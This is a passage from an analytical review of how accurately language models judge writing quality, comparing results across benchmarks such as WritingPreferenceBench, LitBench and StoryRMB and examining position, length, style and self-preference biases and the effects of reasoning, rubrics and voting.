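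The average of 57.7% is a little higher than the 54.3% for the 2025 judges, but this isn't good evidence of progress, because the two studies used different models and procedures. The procedures may matter more than the models. In the original test, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored about 48% over both languages. In the second run, the much smaller Qwen3-32B scored 61.6% without extended reasoning, a gap of more than four standard errors. It is more likely that the wording of the prompt, the order of the texts or the handling of replies lowered the larger model's score in 2025 than that the smaller model is the better judge of writing. No judge in the second run scored below 50%, which is consistent with this explanation.

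Other reappearances of the 2025 scores don't confirm them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) lists English results for Claude 4 Opus, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash that match the originals to the decimal in every genre, so they are almost certainly copies.

A search found no scores for the leading models of late 2026 on any of these writing benchmarks. The nearest evidence comes from *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, which used two 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, to rate stories from 1 to 5. Across 100 stories, their ratings correlated with the average of three human raters at 0.62 for craft, 0.63 for structure and 0.44 for originality. These correlations are respectable, especially since the human raters agreed only slightly with one another. But the stories differed widely in quality,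 because they came from six small models of quite uneven ability, which had to work new instructions into half of their stories as they wrote. The ratings don't show how often the same judges would pick the better of two texts that are close in quality.

The study's direct comparisons look much worse, with 40% agreement on quality and 63% on following instructions. Chance-corrected agreement, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.08 for quality and 0.54 for instructions. With only 30 pairs, the Wilson intervals are wide (25% to 58% for quality and 45% to 78% for instructions), so even the difference between the two is uncertain.

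Taking a majority vote among several models may not make zero-shot judging reliable, since voting can't correct mistakes the models share. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested a vote of eight zero-shot judges on a different task, predicting which of two chatbot replies containing advertising people prefer. The vote was less accurate than one small model trained on human preferences.

### Why other benchmarks give different figures

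Prompted judges score considerably higher on LitBench's pairs of Reddit stories. Fein and colleagues tested ten judges, averaging over both orders of each pair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate, at 73.1%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 (71.0%), GPT-4.1 (70.2%), and DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini (both 70.0%). The small open models did worse, with 59.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, though the slightly larger Gemma 3 12B reached 65.7%.

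A simple calculation gives a standard error of about 1 point, which is somewhat too low because the 2,480 pairs reuse many of the 3,543 stories. *EnGRICH* (2026) also mentions that the released file contains repeated comparisons. The leading models are still clearly ahead of the small ones, but the order of the top five is doubtful.

On the Writing Quality Benchmark, where chance is 50%, GPT-4o scored 40.9%, DeepSeek-R1 46.0%, o1 51.7% and o3 64.3%. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that zero-shot models score below chance or a few points above it, which is true of the first three but not of o3. The low scores come largely from the Synthetic Mirror pairs, where models often preferred AI prose to that of famous authors. Without those pairs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 score almost exactly 50% and o1 scores 58%, while o3 stays at about 63%.

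In StoryRMB, a judge picks the best of four stories, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. *StoryAlign* reports accuracies of 66.3% for GPT-4o, 62.4% for Grok-3, 56.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.5% for Qwen3-8B and 24.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Bradley–Terry model can roughly convert these to accuracies on pairs. If the best story is s times as strong as each of the other three, a judge picks it from four with probability s / (s + 3) and from two with probability s / (s + 1). GPT-4o's 66.3% then corresponds to about 86% on pairs, which would be the highest score on any of these benchmarks.

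Some judges appear in more than one of the tests, which helps to show how much depends on the benchmark:

| Judge | WritingPreferenceBench, English | LitBench | Writing Quality Benchmark | StoryRMB (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 71.0 | 46.0 | – |
| o4-mini | 56.6 | 70.0 | – | – |
| o3 | 48.1 | – | 64.3 | – |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 40.9 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7 | – | – | 56.8 |
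| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 58.1 | – | 24.3 |

No single accuracy figure seems to describe how well a model judges writing. The same model can look decent on one benchmark and useless on another, and the ranking of models changes too. OpenAI's o3 was the best prompted judge on the Writing Quality Benchmark and one of the worst on WritingPreferenceBench, while GPT-4o was the worst on the Writing Quality Benchmark and the best on StoryRMB.

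GPT-4o's results on StoryRMB and Synthetic Mirror are the easiest to reconcile. A judge with preferences typical of language models has an advantage on StoryRMB, because other language models helped choose many of the winning stories, but a disadvantage on Synthetic Mirror. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Grok also wrote many of the StoryRMB candidates, and any bias toward their own stories could have raised or lowered their scores.

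The gap between LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench is harder to explain. LitBench pairs two human stories and WritingPreferenceBench pairs two AI texts, so a preference for AI prose over human prose can't affect either. The wider range of genres in WritingPreferenceBench doesn't explain the gap, because DeepSeek-R1 scored only 41% on its English fiction. Text length doesn't seem to explain it either, because accuracy didn't fall for the longer texts when Chen and colleagues divided their sample by length.

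Prompting probably accounts for some of the gap. LitBench tuned its prompts on labelled pairs and tried some that described what Reddit users like, while WritingPreferenceBench gave every judge the same general instruction. Predicting upvotes may also be an easier task, since a twist or a good joke is fairly easy to spot. Familiarity with the stories could have helped too. LitBench excluded stories from before 2023 because models were more likely to have seen them in training, but models released in 2025 may have seen some of the later ones as well.

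AI texts may also be harder for AI judges to compare. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators marked down competent but predictable prose. Training has pushed language models towards much the same prose, so they may not detect that it is predictable, or may not penalize it. This is a guess, but it would explain why judges do worse on pairs of AI texts than on pairs of Reddit stories, even though the annotators' scores for the two AI texts in a pair were usually far apart.

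### Do larger models judge better?

Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but most offer a larger and a smaller version, and these allow a rough comparison.

| Larger model | Smaller model | Test | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Doubao-1.5-Lite | WritingPreferenceBench | +15.0 English, +11.0 Chinese |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | WritingPreferenceBench | +8.2 English, +10.5 Chinese |
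| Claude 4 Opus | Claude 4 Sonnet | WritingPreferenceBench | +5.3 English, +3.2 Chinese |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | LitBench | +7.2 |
| o3 | o4-mini | WritingPreferenceBench | −8.5 English, −1.5 Chinese |

The larger model is more accurate in every family except OpenAI's reasoning models. Models within a family also differ in training, so size may not be the cause, but the larger of two models from one developer is usually the safer choice.

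Size does not reliably predict accuracy across models from different developers. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B are the same size, but on StoryRMB Qwen3-8B picked the best story more than half the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did no better than guessing. Qwen3-235B, one of the largest open models tested on WritingPreferenceBench, came last in English. This may be why Fein and colleagues write in one place that accuracy scales unpredictably with size and in another that it improves meaningfully. The first claim is defensible when comparing different model families, and the second when comparing models within a family.

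Nor are newer models reliably better. Doubao-1.5-Pro beat all the later ByteDance models on WritingPreferenceBench by at least 6 points in each language.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Ying and colleagues say that reasoning doesn't make models more accurate judges of writing. They report a correlation of 0.08 between reasoning ability and accuracy, and note that ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't use extended reasoning, beat Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, which does. This evidence is weaker than it looks because their list of "standard" models includes DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which were both built as reasoning models, so the comparison doesn't properly separate reasoning models from standard ones. Comparing Doubao with Claude also mixes the effect of reasoning with every other difference between the two models.

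Comparisons between models from the same company suggest, if anything, that reasoning helps. Doubao-1.6-thinking beat Seed 1.6, which adapts how much it reasons to the task, by 10.6 points in English and 8.7 in Chinese. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' results on the Writing Quality Benchmark, o1 scored almost 11 points higher than GPT-4o, although they write that reasoning models do not significantly outperform others. On Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts, o1 led by 21 points. These models differ in more than reasoning, so the gains may have another cause.

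The cleanest test of reasoning is to switch it on and off in the same model. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B. Reasoning raised its accuracy on the writing pairs from 61.6% to 63.9%, a gain that could easily be due to chance, and lowered its average across all LongJudgeBench tasks from 57.6% to 52.5%. On LitBench, DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3, the model family it was developed from, by one point.

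A small effect from reasoning is less surprising given that both LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench ask every judge, including the "non-reasoning" ones, to justify its choice. These experiments therefore mostly compare short explanations with long ones. The content of an explanation may matter more than its length. Fein and colleagues found that judges were right more often, by 14.8%, when their explanations discussed the plot, while most other features of the explanations made little difference. That doesn't prove that thinking about plot improves a verdict, because stories with a clear difference in plot may be easier to judge.

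## What sways a verdict besides the quality of the writing

The order in which two texts appear can change which one a model prefers, even though the writing stays the same. In their retest of WritingPreferenceBench, Chen and colleagues counted how often each judge chose a different text when the order was reversed in the 263 pairs. Kimi-K2.6 did so on about one pair in ten and GPT-4o-mini on nearly four in five, so most of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts depended on the order of the texts.

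### The order of the texts

The accuracy figures from that retest conceal these contradictions. A judge that flips picks the same position twice, so it is right in one order and wrong in the other, and the pair counts as half right. Suppose a judge flips on a share f of the pairs and is right on a share a of the pairs it judges consistently. If there are no ties or failed replies,

accuracy = f/2 + (1 − f) × a.

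Rearranging gives a = (accuracy − f/2) / (1 − f). The last two columns below are calculated from the flip rates and accuracies that Chen and colleagues report.

| Judge | Order-flip rate, % | Accuracy over both orders, % | Accuracy on consistent pairs, % | Consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 235 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 16.0 | 61.6 | 63.8 | 221 |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9 | 59.1 | 61.1 | 216 |
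| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 21.3 | 63.9 | 67.6 | 207 |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0 | 52.7 | 54.9 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0 | 58.4 | 72.0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7 | 51.1 | 55.4 | 56 |

The assumption about ties and failed replies seems safe here. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, gave 307 correct verdicts out of 526. Each of its 163 flipped pairs contributed one correct verdict, and the remaining 144 came from 72 pairs with two each. The same calculation gives a whole number of pairs for all eight judges, which would be unlikely if failed replies were common.

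A judge can evidently be consistent without being accurate. Kimi-K2.6 is the most consistent of the eight, but it is right on only 57% of the pairs it judges consistently. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flips on most pairs and is right on 72% of the rest. The higher percentage doesn't show that DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the better judge of writing, because the two percentages cover different pairs. The 100 pairs it judged consistently may be easier, and Kimi-K2.6 may have done just as well on them. The 72% also has a standard error of 4.5 points.

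A judge that chose at random would reverse its verdict on half of the pairs when the two texts swapped places, so a reversal rate well above 50% means that the judge favours one position. GPT-4o-mini reversed its verdicts about as often as a judge that picked the same position 88% of the time, regardless of the texts. It was right on 31 of the 56 pairs it judged consistently, which is no better than guessing.

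A judge can be more consistent on questions where it agrees less with people. On the 30 pairs in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, the judge kept its preference when the two texts swapped order in 83.3% of pairs for creative quality and 76.7% for following instructions. Yet its agreement with the human reviewer was much lower on quality than on instructions. The sample is tiny, but it shows why a low flip rate is poor evidence that a judge's preferences match readers'.

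A model's lean towards one position can change with the layout of the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first position in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second position in both orders on 1%. When the article came last, those figures were 7% and 26%. The judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. The same pattern may not hold for stories, because a writing request is much shorter than an article.

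Position bias also depends on the task, so a flip rate from one kind of text is a poor guide to another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no lean towards either position when it compared news summaries, although it flipped on 62% of the writing pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second position on the same summaries. It picked whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once.

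*Beyond Correctness* doesn't describe how its script ordered the texts in the original 2025 test. If the chosen text had always come first, a judge that flipped with the order as often as GPT-4o-mini could have scored anywhere from 12% to 90%, depending on which position it favoured. For a judge as steady as Kimi-K2.6, the range would be only 51% to 61%. None of the 28 scores from 2025 is very high or very low, so the script probably mixed the order. Even so, a score of 55% could come from a steady judge that often picks the wrong text, or from one that flips on most pairs and is usually right on the others.

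### Length

Language models often prefer longer texts, though most of the evidence comes from tasks other than storytelling. In the comparison of news summaries by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, even though winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. They then had the summarising models redraft until each summary was about a tenth as long as its article. The average gap fell to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

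The judges may have been right to prefer the longer summaries, which may have contained more of the important facts, but the study had no human labels to check against. Chen and colleagues describe a clearer mistake, in which Qwen3-Max gave a long report on computational chemistry 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. The report covered a good deal of general background but spent only a few sentences on the question.

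For stories, whether a judge favours longer or shorter texts can vary with the model and the question. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had versions of two small open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from successive stages of training judge pairs of short stories. Asked which story was better, the fully trained Zephyr model favoured longer stories and the fully trained OLMo-2 model favoured shorter ones. If their formula uses natural logarithms, doubling a story's length relative to the other story's raised its chance of winning by about 12 percentage points with Zephyr and lowered it by about 11 with OLMo-2. Both effects had more than doubled during training. Asked which story was more creative, OLMo-2 favoured longer stories as well.

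Human readers aren't consistent about length either. The Reddit votes behind LitBench favoured longer stories, but the annotators in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) showed no significant length preference in 500 comparisons.

The effect of a length bias on a benchmark score depends on how often the chosen text is the longer one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias (LB) as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the preferred answer is longer, minus its accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. Let b be the plain average of those two accuracies, and s the share of pairs in which the chosen text is longer. Then

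score = b + (s − ½) × LB.

If the longer text won 65% of pairs, a length bias of 20 points would add 3 points to a judge's score.

Because WritingPreferenceBench's chosen texts tend to be longer, a judge that prefers longer texts probably scores higher there, though nobody can calculate how much higher without s. A moderate bias couldn't explain Doubao-1.5-Pro's 68.7%, but it might explain most of the margin above 50% for a judge that scored 54%. A judge that prefers short texts would lose points for the same reason, which is another way a score could fall below 50%.

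### A taste for machine-like prose

In the Writing Quality Benchmark, GPT-4o preferred imitations to award-winning originals, which suggests that language models favor prose that resembles their own. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) looked for the same preference with less celebrated authors. The researchers took 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write another 100. In 441 evaluations, 115 people rated stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing who or what had written them. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B then rated every story on the same qualities.

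| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Llama, human stories | Llama, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People's ratings of the human and AI stories differed significantly on only two of the eleven qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and both favoured the AI stories. Llama rated the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven and gave every one of them full marks for creativity. Among the human stories, its ratings correlated most strongly with people's for elaboration, at only 0.31, and essentially not at all for surprise (0.01).

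Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so it is better described as a preference for AI prose in general. Translation also weakens the comparison with people. The site offered every story in both Italian and English, and 91% of participants were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read in Italian was reading AI-worded prose in both the human and AI sets, which could have hidden differences in style that were plain in English. The low correlations may also partly reflect noise, because each story had only about two human ratings.

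One possible explanation is that judges rate text higher when they can easily predict it. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the words in a text. Llama's ratings on all eleven qualities fell as perplexity rose. People's ratings mostly fell too, but only slightly, so some of this preference may be reasonable.

If predictability sways a judge, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant could be the cause, since it makes a model's own writing more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by having the model from each training stage of OLMo-2 and Zephyr write stories for ten prompts, then judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers recorded the probability that the judge gave to each answer, averaged it over both orders of the pair, and estimated how much it depended on predictability when length was held constant.

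Training changed how the models wrote much more than how they judged. After training, OLMo-2's stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token (a word or part of a word) and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising, as measured by a model from the other family. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. The experiment was small enough to miss a modest effect, but the researchers put the upper limit on any increase at about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

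These results conflict if judges favour AI stories for their predictability and learn that preference during post-training. But Llama's ratings show how strong a fully trained judge's preference is, while the second study shows how much post-training changed it. OLMo-2 already slightly preferred predictable stories before post-training, though Zephyr didn't. The second study also used much smaller judges and no human-written stories, so it couldn't detect a preference for AI writing over human writing.

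It is also hard to make a story less predictable without making it worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini raised Zephyr's temperature so that it chose less likely words. They read four of the resulting pairs without knowing which story was which, and scored the ordinary stories 5 out of 5 for coherence and the altered ones 2, 3, 4 and 4. One altered story included a river on a map and then a question about why the river was missing from the map, so a judge that rejects such a story is reacting to a real fault.

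A third study, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, makes predictability look less likely as the main explanation. It compared stories by reasoning models with stories by ordinary ones. Its model judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while the seven human readers did so in 55.2% of their choices. But the reasoning models' stories were harder for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models that made up the judge, to predict. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, but sentence length can't fully explain its preference either, because it chose DeepSeek-R1's story over DeepSeek-V3's in 19 of 20 pairs, and those stories barely differed in sentence length. Judges probably favour some features of AI style, but nobody has yet isolated them.

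That judge would still score respectably on a test of agreement with readers. Because it nearly always picked the same side, it must have matched about 55% of individual readers' choices, slightly more often than the readers matched one another. When readers are this divided, an extreme bias can leave a judge's accuracy almost unchanged.

Self-preference in the strict sense, where a judge favours its own text, is easiest to study where answers are right or wrong. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had five models answer questions about long passages and then judge pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answers better than the other models' 73% of the time, but they were better only 66% of the time according to the answer key. The weaker models underrated their own answers.

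Mahbub and Feng found that replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. But the bias grew stronger when the judge paraphrased the competing answer, which put both answers in its own style. Since style no longer distinguished the answers, the judges seem to have chosen the one they agreed with. Disguising the style of two stories may likewise leave a judge preferring the kind of plot it would have written.

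Self-preference probably has a limited effect on WritingPreferenceBench, even though the makers of the three top-scoring English judges also supplied texts for it. If the twenty writing models appeared equally often, each would have a text in about a tenth of the pairs. A judge that always picked its own text, was right every time, and guessed on the other pairs would score about 5 percentage points above chance. The gain could be larger if one model wrote many of the texts the benchmark marks as better, but the benchmark's paper doesn't break the pairs down by writer.

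### The wording of the question

Before measuring taste, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether their judges could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. The result depended on one word in the question. The table gives the share of 60 pairs in which the judge preferred the intact story.

| Judge | Asked which is "better", % | Asked which is "more creative", % |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, before post-training | 100 | 95 |
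| OLMo-2, after imitating example answers | 97 | 47 |
| OLMo-2, fully trained | 98 | 48 |
| Zephyr, before post-training | 97 | 88 |
| Zephyr, after imitating example answers | 88 | 13 |
| Zephyr, fully trained | 98 | 40 |

The trained OLMo-2 judges mostly answered "A" regardless of the order of the texts, which is why they scored close to 50%. Zephyr's middle stage confidently chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. The researchers suggest that it took "creative" to mean "unusual", which would favor scrambled text. The question about which response was "better" contained a grammatical error ("the more better response"), but two of the judges passed again after the researchers corrected it.

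Even when asked which story was better, the judges also preferred a story written for the right prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. These are small models by current standards, and a leading model would surely detect scrambled text. But the instruction for WritingPreferenceBench names creativity as a criterion, and it is unclear whether the word also distorts larger judges' choices in subtler ways.

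Chen and colleagues reran their judges with a fuller instruction that included a rubric, a list of criteria to apply before choosing. On the writing pairs, the rubric raised the average score of the eight judges by only 0.2 points. GPT-5.2 rose from 52.7% to 57.2%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not change, and the other six fell by at most 1.3 points. The rubric may have helped GPT-5.2, but with 263 pairs and eight judges, a single gain of this size could be luck.

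In the same study, however, rubrics raised the judges' average accuracy on one set of research reports from 54.8% to 70.8%. Experts had scored those reports on qualities such as comprehensiveness and readability, and a judge given that list can look for the same qualities. The writing annotators also had a rubric, but terms like "original" and "engaging" leave most of the decision to the reader, so giving them to a judge adds little information.

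Changing the judging procedure instead of the criteria has had mixed results. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, one prompt variant made the judge record its findings on each component before giving an overall preference. The judge was no more consistent with this prompt, keeping its preference about quality in 80.0% of swapped pairs, compared with 83.3% for the simple prompt. Zarei and colleagues asked judges about four qualities of each summary separately. Without other changes, this made the judges contradict themselves more often in seven of eight settings.

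### What swapping, abstaining and voting can repair

Showing each pair in both orders keeps a judge's bias towards one position from favouring either text overall. If the judge changes its choice when the order is swapped, the pair still yields no verdict and counts as half right. Swapping the order also doesn't reduce biases towards features of the texts themselves. A judge that always picks the longer text, for example, makes the same choice in both orders, so it would score perfectly for consistency.

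The user can go further and discard every pair on which the judge gives inconsistent verdicts. At the retest's rates, filtering 1,000 pairs this way would leave 380 verdicts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about 106 of them wrong, and 894 from Kimi-K2.6, about 388 of them wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's smaller set might make better training data. But the filter may also remove the close decisions that would be most useful for training a writing model, and it can't make the remaining verdicts match human taste.

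In the study of summaries, Zarei and colleagues found almost no difference in similarity between flipped and consistent pairs. On a scale where 1 means a near-identical meaning, the flipped pairs averaged 0.876 and the consistent ones 0.868. The researchers attribute the flips to judges falling back on position when they can't detect a difference in quality, which similarity in wording doesn't capture.

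Letting the judge declare a tie can make that problem worse. DeepSeek-V3.1 declared a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs when the article came first, yet its contradiction rate rose from 53% to 70%. The option worked better when the judge also had to analyze both summaries in writing on each quality before choosing. Together, the two changes cut contradictions by 44% to 65%, counting a tie in only one order as a contradiction. But the judges then called the summaries equal in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%. The study had no human labels to test whether those few verdicts were more accurate.

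A vote among several judges can't correct the mistakes they share, and they seem to share many. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three models each agreed with people about 70% of the time on questions without an objectively correct answer. If their errors were independent, any two would agree about 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). They actually agreed about 80% of the time, so they must often have been wrong together. All three also leaned towards the second response, so a vote wouldn't cancel that bias.

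A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent judges. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a correlation of 0.206, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The nine in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. At a fixed correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, so adding more similar judges would never bring the total to five in the first study or three in the second. Choosing judges from different companies may reduce the correlation, but neither model family nor prompt style accounted for most of the shared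 errors in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

The one-sided judge of psychological depth was also a panel, but unlike the other two, it judged stories. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* selected the panel's members because their combined scores correlated with human ratings at 0.646 on an earlier set of stories. On the newer stories, the panel still chose the reasoning model's work in all but one pair.

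## Differences between genres: fiction, poetry, scripts, humour and functional writing

An overall score on WritingPreferenceBench averages over eight genres, and a judge can do well in one and badly in another. The table below shows the 14 judges' average accuracy in each genre, calculated from the individual scores in *Beyond Correctness*, and the range from the worst judge to the best.

| Genre | English pairs | English mean, % | English range, % | Chinese pairs | Chinese mean, % | Chinese range, % |
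|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 242 | 61.7 | 55–74 | 107 | 46.5 | 37–55 |
| Promotional writing | 227 | 59.6 | 46–75 | 118 | 37.5 | 28–48 |
| Non-fiction | 128 | 56.1 | 42–68 | 59 | 61.2 | 53–73 |
| Fiction | 321 | 53.2 | 41–71 | 172 | 65.7 | 51–80 |
| Funny writing | 205 | 48.9 | 41–59 | 109 | 45.3 | 36–57 |
| Poetry | 25 | 64.7 | 50–80 | 11 | 55.9 | 36–73 |
| Scripts | 23 | 32.4 | 17–57 | 11 | 62.3 | 36–73 |
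| Role-playing | 29 | 49.8 | 41–72 | 13 | 46.7 | 39–69 |

The pair counts are also calculated from the scores. A judge can only get a whole number of pairs right, so every score in a genre should be a whole number divided by that genre's pair count. The scores in the smallest Chinese genres fit elevenths, and nearly all the English script scores fit twenty-thirds. The pair counts add up to exactly 1,200 and 600, which is a good sign that they are right. The reward models' scores fit slightly different counts, such as 184 pairs of Chinese fiction instead of 172, so the two tests may have sorted a few pairs differently.

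Two of Claude 4 Sonnet's scores don't match the full number of pairs. Its 31.8% on English scripts is 7 of 22, and its 50.0% on English poetry must be 12 of 24, so one pair is missing from each. Most likely, the scoring script dropped replies without a readable verdict instead of marking them wrong. If it did this for every judge, unreadable replies can't explain the scores below 50%, and it becomes more likely that those judges preferred the texts that the annotators rejected.

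### How much of the variation is noise?

The project page for *Beyond Correctness* describes the swings between genres as "severe brittleness", and the paper's abstract reports that individual models range from 18.2% to 81.8%. Those figures match reward models' scores of 2 and 9 out of 11 on Chinese poetry. The project page also lists the best and worst genre for five of the judges. Six of the ten entries are poetry or scripts, which are among the smallest genres and so the most likely to produce extreme scores by chance. The list also mixes the two languages, so promotional writing appears as both the best and the worst genre for Doubao-1.5-Pro.

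The genre spread is the standard deviation of one judge's accuracy across genres. Even a judge with the same underlying accuracy everywhere would have some spread, because each genre is a limited sample. For a judge near 50%, the expected figure in percentage points is roughly

spread from noise = √(average over genres of 2,500 / n),

where n is the number of pairs in a genre. The next table compares this with the average spread of the 14 judges. The rows for all eight genres use the published spreads, and the other two use spreads recalculated without poetry, scripts and role-playing.

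| Scores included | Spread from noise alone | Average spread of the judges |
|---|---|---|
| English, all eight genres | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| Chinese, all eight genres | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| English, five largest genres | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Chinese, five largest genres | 5.0 | 12.0 |

On the published figures, noise could explain most of the variation in the judges' accuracy across genres in Chinese, while the variation in English is clearly larger than noise would produce. But the three smallest genres carry three-eighths of the weight in that calculation and contain only 6% of the pairs. Without them, the Chinese variation is more than twice what noise predicts, and the English variation exceeds noise by much less. So the judges' accuracy does depend on genre, especially in Chinese, but the paper's most striking numbers are poor evidence for it.

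Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2% on Chinese fiction (172 pairs) and 44.9% on Chinese promotional writing (118 pairs), a gap of more than six standard errors. Ying and colleagues highlight a wider gap, between its 80.0% on English poetry (20 of 25 pairs) and its 34.8% on English scripts (8 of 23). With so few pairs, the Wilson intervals are 61% to 91% for poetry and 19% to 55% for scripts. This gap is probably real too, but it could be anywhere from small to very large.

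Agreement among the judges can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Thirteen of the 14 scored below 50% on English scripts, but they all judged the same 23 pairs, so a few odd pairs could have lowered every score. A strict way to allow for this is to treat the 14 judges as one judge with their average score, which puts English scripts only 1.7 standard errors below 50%. Only four of the 16 averages in the first table are more than two standard errors from 50%. English functional documents, English promotional writing and Chinese fiction are above it, and Chinese promotional writing is below it.

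The test is too strict, since the judges don't all make the same mistakes. If their errors overlapped as much as those of the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the English script result would be about 2.6 standard errors below 50%. That would be fairly convincing if the genre had been chosen in advance, but it is less so because this result was singled out as the lowest of sixteen averages.

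### Functional documents and professional writing

The functional genre covers résumés, meeting minutes, product manuals and proposals, along with eulogies and argumentative essays. Annotators judged whether a document's purpose is immediately clear, whether it is complete, and whether it follows the usual format. A judge can check much of this against the request, which may be why all 14 judges scored above 50% in English, 12 of them by more than guessing would explain. But the judges averaged 46.5% in Chinese, so checkable criteria aren't enough to make a genre easy.

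The standard also required more than completeness. The scoring guide gives "a competent product manual" as an example of work that deserves only 2 out of 3. A judge that checks only for completeness will therefore fail to distinguish some of the chosen documents from the rejected ones.

Models are good at checking functional writing against a list of criteria. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, experts and models judged whether answers to 101 tasks met each item on such a list. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.60, about the same as the experts' agreement with each other (0.59). But on WritingPreferenceBench's English functional documents, the same model picked the document people preferred only 58.3% of the time, modestly better than the 50% expected by chance.

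*Vibe Patenting* (2026) found a similar split within a single kind of document. It compared a patent attorney's scores for drafts on five qualities with a model judge's scores, averaged over five runs. The overall correlation was 0.717, with the closest match on the quality of the figures. The correlation was only 0.103 for the strength of the claims, which set out what a patent protects. The judge's claim scores were close to the attorney's on average, so the average error would not have shown that the judge could barely tell strong claims from weak ones. However, only one attorney took part, and another might have scored the claims differently.

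Results for academic writing are mixed. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a Qwen judge's scores for how well a literature review covered its field had a rank correlation of 0.55 with experts' scores, but the judge struggled to distinguish good analysis from plausible but wrong statements. It also rated human drafts far below AI drafts for overall usefulness, with an Elo rating of 310 against 2,490 for GPT-5.2, whereas the experts ranked the human drafts first.

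When both texts are AI-written, a judge can agree with readers as often as they agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five participants compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. A GPT-5.5 judge agreed with 68% of the individual choices, while two participants agreed with each other 58% of the time. Ten pairs is a very small sample, and the interval for the judge's agreement rate is 54% to 80%. A judge that predicts the popular choice would also be expected to get this result, since the popular choice matches individual choices more often than a typical reader's does.

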